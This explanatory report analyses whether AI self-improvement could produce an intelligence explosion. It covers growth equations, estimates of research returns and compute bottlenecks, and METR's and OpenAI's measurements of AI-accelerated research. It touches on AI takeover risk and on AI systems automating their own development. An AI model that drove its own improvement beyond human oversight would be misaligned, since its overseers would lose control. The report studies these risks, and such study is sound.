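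People who put survival first reply that humanity can fix its other problems only if it survives. A later government can repeal an unjust law or break up a monopoly, but nobody can reverse extinction.

The reply succeeds against critics who want to ignore extinction because it is speculative. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) responds to a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit for an acceptable risk to the human species. These critics therefore need to be almost certain that the danger isn't real.

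But a danger can be worth taking seriously without deserving most of the money and attention. Price himself wants people to address both short-term and long-term risks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends putting most effort into more urgent problems while preparing for the existential ones. Some present harms are also irreversible. If a biased system helps send an innocent person to prison, later reform will not give back the lost years. The reply also does not settle whether companies use warnings of extinction to avoid regulation, which they could do even if the warnings were true.

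The reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse works only for mistakes that survivors could correct. Survivors might rewrite a bad law about AI agents, but they could not vote out a regime with a perfectly loyal army. A permanent dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so people who want to prevent all existential catastrophes already have reason to worry about it, unlike those who care only about extinction.

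This can change which policy looks best. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that merging all AGI development into one project might reduce the pressure to neglect safety, but could also give too much power to whoever ran it. Suppose the merger lowered the chance of extinction from 10 to 8 per cent and raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 10 to 15 per cent. Someone who thought only about extinction would support the merger, but someone who considered the dictatorship more than 40 per cent as bad as extinction would oppose it.

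Kulveit and colleagues can fully accept the reply, because they fear extinction too, but they disagree about how to prevent it. If they are right, people could lose their influence, and eventually their lives, even after developers align every AI system with its owner's intentions.

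## Whether self-improvement can sustain itself

The risk of an AI takeover and the hopes for early cures and a century's progress in a decade all rest on the assumption that AI will far exceed human ability. Whether it does so quickly depends on whether recursive self-improvement can outpace diminishing returns. Economists and philosophers have modeled this mathematically, but the answer depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

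### The growth equation

Let *A* be the capability or efficiency of AI. Many models assume that it grows at a yearly rate of

*k* × *A*^*r*,

where *k* sets the starting pace and the exponent *r* determines how the pace changes as AI improves. If *r* is 1, AI that is twice as good improves by twice as much each year, so *A* keeps doubling at regular intervals. This is exponential growth. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

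Suppose *k* is 0.5 per year and *A* starts at 1. It then reaches these values:

| Time | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 3.7 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 12 | 102 |
| 6 years | 10 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 6.5 years | 12 | 26 | 219,000 |
| 6.7 years | 13 | 28 | infinite |

During the first year the three paths are almost identical, so rough measurements could not tell them apart.

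An exponent below 1 slows progress but doesn't stop it. With *r* at 0.8, *A* still grows a thousandfold in about 30 years, compared with 14 years when *r* is 1 (exponential growth) and less than 6 when *r* is 1.3.

### Where the exponent comes from

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent models derive *r* from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's equation, technology improves at a rate of

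*δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*),

where *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* measures how well extra researchers add up. If it is 1, doubling the staff doubles the progress. If it is 0.7, doubling the staff raises progress by only 62 per cent, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.4, a fixed group of researchers achieves 24 per cent less percentage growth each time *A* doubles.

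With a fixed number of human researchers, *r* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by the steady growth in the number of people doing research. AI changes the calculation because more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If AI does all the research, the workforce is the amount of computing power multiplied by *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation adds *λ* to the exponent, so

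*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Growth is therefore faster than exponential if *λ* is greater than *β*. For example, if *λ* is 0.7, *r* is 1.3 when *β* is 0.4 and 0.8 when *β* is 0.9. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that *β* is above zero, but to rule out an explosion in this model, he would have to show that *β* is at least as large as *λ*.

In this derivation *A* stands for efficiency, so the model describes a growing number of AI researchers who do not become more intelligent. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to make themselves more intelligent.

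*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the usual model assumes that enough researchers can make up for any lack of talent. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do. A bigger workforce doesn't help with a task that none of its members can do. This is a strong objection to predictions based on millions of mediocre AI researchers, but a weak one if each AI researcher is as good as Radford.

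### Why the rounds have to get shorter

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping produce the next. In practice, AI systems have to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute. Ord shows that this delay makes a large difference.

If *r* is 2, *k* is 1 and *A* starts at 1, the equation makes *A* infinite after one year of continuous improvement. If the same gain, *A* squared, arrives only once a year, *A* rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite on every date, however large the steps are, because there have been only a finite number of steps, each of finite size.

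To reach infinity by some date, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds of self-improvement before then. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero, fast enough for all the rounds to fit in the time available. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the times shrink too slowly, because their total eventually passes any limit. Halving the time each round is fast enough, as in the earlier example where infinitely many generations fitted into two years. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition. He proves that a mathematical singularity occurs exactly when the condition holds and the total gain from all the rounds passes any limit, which can happen even if the individual gains get smaller.

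Two of Ord's examples show that whether growth has a mathematical singularity has little to do with how dangerous it is. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, *A* has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years, but it remains finite at every date. In the second, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. *A* reaches infinity after about a hundred years, but rises by only about 70 in the first fifty. The first path is far more worrying for human survival, although only the second has a mathematical singularity.

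Continuous models also allow growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. This happens if *A* grows at a rate of *A* × log *A*. Ord suggests this could happen if AI researchers learned from one another, so that each contributed slightly more as their number grew. Kurzweil, who expected growth to stay finite, preferred this form.

### Solomonoff's example

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple model of shrinking generation times in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the research behind Moore's law, and doubling the speed of computers doubles the speed of the AI researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on, for a total of four years. The twentieth doubling, which makes computers a million times faster than at the start, comes about two minutes before the end of the fourth year.

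Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers have to build and test the new chips. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth and never reaches infinity. Computers become a million times faster after 7.75 years, compared with 40 years at the original pace of one doubling every two years.

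The millionfold gain would take about five years if the minimum doubling time were one month, and 21 years if it were one year. The model leaves out the growing research effort that Moore's law has needed.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, and improving a model's pretraining, the long first stage of its training, takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools, within seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of the system, so Ord expects these gains to run out unless the model itself improves.

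Daniel Eth and Forethought's Tom Davidson are more hopeful about shortening the slow steps. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they suppose that the first training run takes two months. If each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75 per cent as long, they fit into eight. Developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to speed up training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they might make training three times faster and use the rest to increase its scale tenfold. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion, not prevent it.

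Ord expects training times to eventually reach a minimum. This would end any growth towards infinity, but years of progress could still fit into months if the minimum were short enough.

### Where an explosion would end

Even without a minimum generation time, AI would eventually reach a ceiling. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments, and the solar system has only one star to supply energy. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits far below what physics allows, and training data lacks knowledge that nobody has put into words. Progress might also stop earlier because of a flaw in the AI that started the process. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and not every one would necessarily produce an all-knowing machine.

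Ord describes how an explosion might unfold if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop and AI has a ceiling. Human research first improves AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over the work, the generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once they cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, AI approaches its ceiling and progress levels off.

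The fast exponential phase could produce most of the growth in *A*. If *A* doubled every month, it would multiply by nearly 17 million in two years. This sequence assumes that each round improves AI by about the same proportion. If that proportion shrank, growth in the fast phase would slow even though the rounds stayed short.

Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up in research could be dangerous even if nothing accelerated after that.

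### How measurements can mislead

Ord also points out that the same progress can accelerate on one scale and not on another, as with chess ratings and the odds of winning. Nobody knows which scale is the natural one for intelligence, so people can look at the same AI systems and disagree about whether progress is speeding up. Whether growth tends towards infinity depends less on the choice of scale, because when a quantity rises without limit, so does its logarithm.

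Some measures, however, can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake every 10 hours on average, and later versions make one every 100 hours and then every 1,000. When developers produce a system that makes no mistakes, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

Ord thinks the time horizon, a well-known measure from the evaluation organisation METR, has a similar weakness. It describes the length of the computer tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR uses, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

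Measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether growth will become infinite either. Suppose AI improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, *A* stays finite on every date, even though this might look like the approach to a singularity. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks for reward.

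### Estimates of the return on software research

Eth and Davidson tried to find out which side of the threshold AI research is on. They ask how many times software doubles in capability when the total research ever done on it doubles. They call this number *r*, but this report calls it the research return to distinguish it from the exponent in the growth equation. In Jones's terms, the research return is *λ*/*β* and the exponent is 1 + *λ* − *β*. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.4, the research return is 1.75 and the exponent is 1.3. Both are above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*, so they give the same threshold.

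If the research return is 3, each doubling of software takes 63 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and an infinite number of doublings would take less than three months in total. If the return is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined.

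The estimated return is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, the research group Epoch measured effort by the number of scientists publishing in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

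Eth and Davidson then raised their best guess for the return to between 1 and 4, because developers also improve models after training and new models can do things that no earlier model could do at any price. Each of these might double the return. They then lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the number of chips would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion, while past researchers had ever more chips for experiments. They put the chance of such an explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if AI fully automates AI research and people do nothing to slow it down.

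The final adjustment determines the result, and it is a judgement, because nobody has yet observed AI research with many more researchers and the same number of chips. Suppose again that the first doubling takes a month. With a research return of 0.5, the first three doublings take seven months and the fourth takes another eight. With a return of 2, the model reaches infinity in less than three and a half months.

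Even the speed of past progress is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. One estimate is threefold a year for pretraining, and another is tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. If research effort also grew threefold a year, the research return would be 1 on the lower estimate, which implies steady growth, and about 2.1 on the higher, which implies an explosion.

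In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how much progress might follow once AI had automated AI research. They ran their model many times, each time picking values at random from wide ranges. They assumed an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, and a 60 per cent chance that progress would then accelerate. They also assumed that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before reaching its limits.

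In about 60 per cent of their runs, at least three years of progress took place within one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years did. These percentages depend on the ranges they chose, and the larger gains depend especially on how much room software has left to improve.

### Whether research needs more chips

AI research requires both thinking and experiments, and experiments use chips. If better thinking can replace experiments, a growing population of AI researchers can keep making progress with the chips it has. Otherwise, the researchers will eventually have more ideas than they can test. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, and if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

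Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if this number is above 1, a software intelligence explosion occurs under the condition already given, that *λ* is greater than *β*. If it is below 1, an explosion occurs only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. They find that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI's help.

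They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The basic version of the model gave an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6 per cent more computing per employee. That suggests thinking and computing can easily replace each other.

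The other version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. The largest models have grown enormously, and researchers may have to test their ideas at close to full size. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

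The two versions disagree because they describe the same spending in opposite ways. In the basic version, computing was getting cheaper and companies bought more of it, so they seemed to be replacing people with computing. In the other version, what companies bought was getting more expensive and took up a growing share of their spending, which suggests that they could not do without it.

The data are too limited to show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this is practically the same as assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times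 as much computing as its final training runs.

Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of chips, such as designing experiments better, stopping unpromising ones early, working more on methods that need little computing, and learning from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed reduction in the computing that experiments need doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. More efficient algorithms would not help either, because they allow a better full-size model as well as experiments that use less computing.

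### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

A shortage of chips matters less if AI also helps to produce them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector, the model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

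*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account for general readers, calculates that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns than other research.

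The low thresholds depend on the assumption that more of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI does 5 per cent of the tasks. Under this assumption, each thousandfold increase in the work AI does raises total output by about 41 per cent, so output can grow without limit. But if nothing is complete until people have done the remaining tasks, and those take 95 per cent of the time, output could rise by only about 5 per cent.

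Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They cite the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who argue that once AI work is abundant, adding more of it would achieve less and less. Davidson and colleagues reply that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly finds that AI's effect on any field of research depends on what share of the tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

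The six-year figure also comes from a calculation without those bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues note that explosive growth could take many decades to reach infinity if the feedback were only just strong enough. The same is true of the growth equation, where lowering *r* from 1.3 to 1.01 with *k* at 0.5 postpones infinity from 6.7 years to 200. Davidson and colleagues' model is also continuous, so Ord's result applies to it. If factories and training runs always take some minimum time, output cannot become infinite in six years, though it could still grow enormously.

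### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues are more sceptical about the present. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stopped growing. In their model, it would if the product of three quantities were above 1: how much software improves with more research effort, how much research effort increases with better AI, and how much AI improves with better software.

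One analysis measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It calculates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, it estimates that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. It concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but has been getting stronger and could cross the threshold in the near future.

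If the figure is 9 per cent instead of 15, the product is about 0.6. Each gain in software then leads to further gains 60 per cent as large, which lead to further gains in turn, and the series 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … adds up to 2.5. So if human research and computing power keep growing, software would still eventually improve two and a half times as fast as it would without AI's help. With a product of 0.9, it would improve ten times as fast, so a decade of progress could fit into a year, even though the process would slow down if those inputs stopped growing.

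Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. If AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, the others will eventually limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. They also think AI might become rapidly better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other valuable work. Such an explosion would speed up AI research, but most of the economy, and perhaps most of the dangers, would develop more slowly.

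*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share their improvements, progress can sustain itself across the industry even if it could not within any one of them. For example, suppose each improvement at one of three companies leads to further improvements 0.4 times as large at that company and 0.35 times as large at each of the other two. The total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so progress sustains itself, but measuring a single company in isolation would give only 0.4.

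## What measurements of AI research show so far

Whether recursive self-improvement can outpace diminishing returns depends on how much improvements in AI speed up AI research. In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on this, and an outside group examined internal data from one of them, Anthropic. Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up, and AI is probably one reason. It is much less clear how much of the speed-up comes from AI and whether it will last.

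### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, says they could see test scores of unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, estimates of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, and surveys of its employees. They also held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for the work free of charge.

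METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement behind this estimate was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

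The result depends on which models the calculation includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported because it covers models the company has not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

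METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would be adding about 0.8 years of progress, measured at the old pace, each year. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them and could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, though they saw "signs of life".

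But METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes one in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited that to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor about a year later, so the same method may have produced its gains later there. This would explain the timing well, but it would not explain a further rise in pace, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently gone up again.

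Another possibility is that Anthropic made a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic's large Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump.

Higher spending may also explain part of the acceleration. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress costs more. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data.

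Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone who fears an intelligence explosion. Readers can still compare the 1.9 with public test scores, but they have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust.

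METR also judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. On 10 November it said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the definition, but it based this on a forecast of future models rather than on observations of current ones.

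### The companies' own figures

OpenAI measures how often its coding agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, the company estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied widely with the kind of work:

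| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which alone could raise the average success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of coding tasks. If researchers hand over equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 52 per cent. If they learn to hand over three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it rises to about 66 per cent, even though the agents have not improved. Changes in the tasks could also lower the average, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

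Use of the agents has grown even faster than their success rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com (2026), reports that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. These figures measure effort and cost, and much of the work could add little to OpenAI's research.

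Most of the important ideas still come from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This change is small and depends on people's memories of who thought of what, but it concerns the part of research to which agents had contributed least.

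OpenAI's results do not show the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year for progress since late 2024. The difference is only 17 per cent and could come from the different periods and versions of the index. The agents' workload grew mostly in the last few months, so its effect on new models may not have appeared yet.

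Anthropic reported that the share of its research work that Claude does with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from this data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points out that in Anthropic's graph Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

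### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to these shares. If AI instantly does 80 per cent of a ten-day project, two days of work remain, so the project goes at most five times faster. If people also need a day to check what the AI did, it goes only 3.3 times faster. By the same reasoning, an AI that instantly did 26 per cent of the work would speed up a project by at most 35 per cent.

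The share of work done by AI can rise without any speed-up. If a team does ten tasks and then has AI do ten more that nobody would have bothered with before, AI does half the tasks, but the original ten take just as long as before. A participant in a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls this share a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

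The amount of code has the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold, and Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what this implies about its researchers' speed. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot go faster, faster coding should at most double the output of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the extra code has partly replaced other kinds of work, or that much of it has little value. Kwa finds that the eightfold figure fits a modest speed-up in writing valuable code, but also a speed-up of at least 23 times in writing code of low value. He presents the analysis as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

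Researchers' own estimates don't reliably measure how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

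AI has improved greatly since then, but a later version of the experiment had its own problems. METR paid programmers $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably affected who took part and which tasks they brought. Some also told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks with AI agents, so the time they saved was a poor measure of the value they gained.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If a team of six with agents gets as much done as a team of ten without them, each person with agents is about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and went to a different company's staff, but the resulting figure is far below 12 and closer to METR's estimate. The question probably also made people think about the work that agents cannot do.

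### Reliability and research judgement

AI would have to complete long chains of tasks to do research without people, and Naam argues that it is nowhere near reliable enough. In OpenAI's September data, agents succeeded without help on only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project consisted of twenty such tasks and one failure ruined it, an agent would finish about 5 per cent of such projects.

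In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared AI's test scores with its performance in practice. He estimated that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Predictions based on test scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's task times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field may need only a tenth as long. Even after a tenfold correction, the predictions would be three or four times as long as Naam's estimates.

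These figures are strong evidence that AI cannot yet do research unaided. They are weaker evidence about the future, since an agent that notices its own mistakes can try again. They are also consistent with AI greatly speeding up research now, because a person can step in when an agent fails.

Research also requires judgement about which questions deserve the effort. In "shadow evaluations", researchers give an AI the question behind an unpublished paper, so that it can't copy the answer, and the paper's authors assess the AI's attempt. The authors rejected the attempts. Authors might be too hard on an approach that differs from their own, so it would help to know how they judge attempts by human researchers who have not seen the paper.

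*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more narrowly, by asking AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent about nineteen times in twenty, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

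The test covers only safety proposals, and the experts do not always agree with one another. Even so, models made no visible progress on it over the same months in which they improved enormously at mathematics and coding. If choosing good experiments is a separate skill from these, a company could have a vast AI workforce and still depend on a few people to direct it. One OpenAI researcher thought he could still judge better than AI which ideas were worth pursuing, but had no confidence that this would last.

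### Naam's estimate of the loop

In September Naam calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to automate research eventually, but doubts that even full automation would set off an explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough. He assumes that each gain in AI's ability will produce a smaller speed-up in research, and that faster progress will require exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

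METR's assessment, published two months later, casts doubt on that last point. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop five to ten times below the self-sustaining threshold would eventually make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster than without AI. If AI has instead raised Anthropic's pace by 80 per cent, its loop is at almost half the threshold, or higher if the full effect has yet to appear. That is much stronger than Naam's estimate, but even a doubling of the pace doesn't require a self-sustaining loop.

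Naam could reply that METR's figure is based on tests, which he thinks exaggerate what AI can do. METR itself says it might have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the index focuses on tasks that are easy to check.

### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's weaknesses in research to disappear as quickly as its weaknesses in mathematics did. In three years, AI went from adding unreliably to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which took it 88 hours. In Patel's view, AI has overtaken the best people within a few years wherever developers can check its answers and let it practise thousands of times. He thinks they can do both in AI research too.

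He adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and never stops, so each automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human. These researchers could also build tens of thousands of times as many of the practice environments that models learn from.

The main objection, which also applies to Christiano's comparison with mathematics, is that research results take longer and cost more to check than proofs. If experiments take up half of a project's time, AI that thinks 50 times as fast can only about double the project's speed. Practicing research is also expensive, because each of thousands of attempts at a new training method could require a training run. Checking is also less conclusive than in mathematics, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

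Patel's argument is therefore strongest for research that people can test quickly and cheaply. Even there, OpenAI's figures are mixed. Its agents succeeded least often at writing code for the systems that run finished models, although engineers can measure the speed of those systems directly. Much of the rest of that work may be harder to check, but the result suggests that AI will not necessarily master a task just because people can score it.

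Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a related obstacle. AI can produce its own training data in mathematics and coding, because programs can throw out wrong answers. For other work, it may first need a new method for learning from far fewer examples. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms would prevent further progress within the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment.

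Experts disagree about how far the loop of AI improving AI will go. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies, who know more about the newest systems but also have more reason to believe in them.

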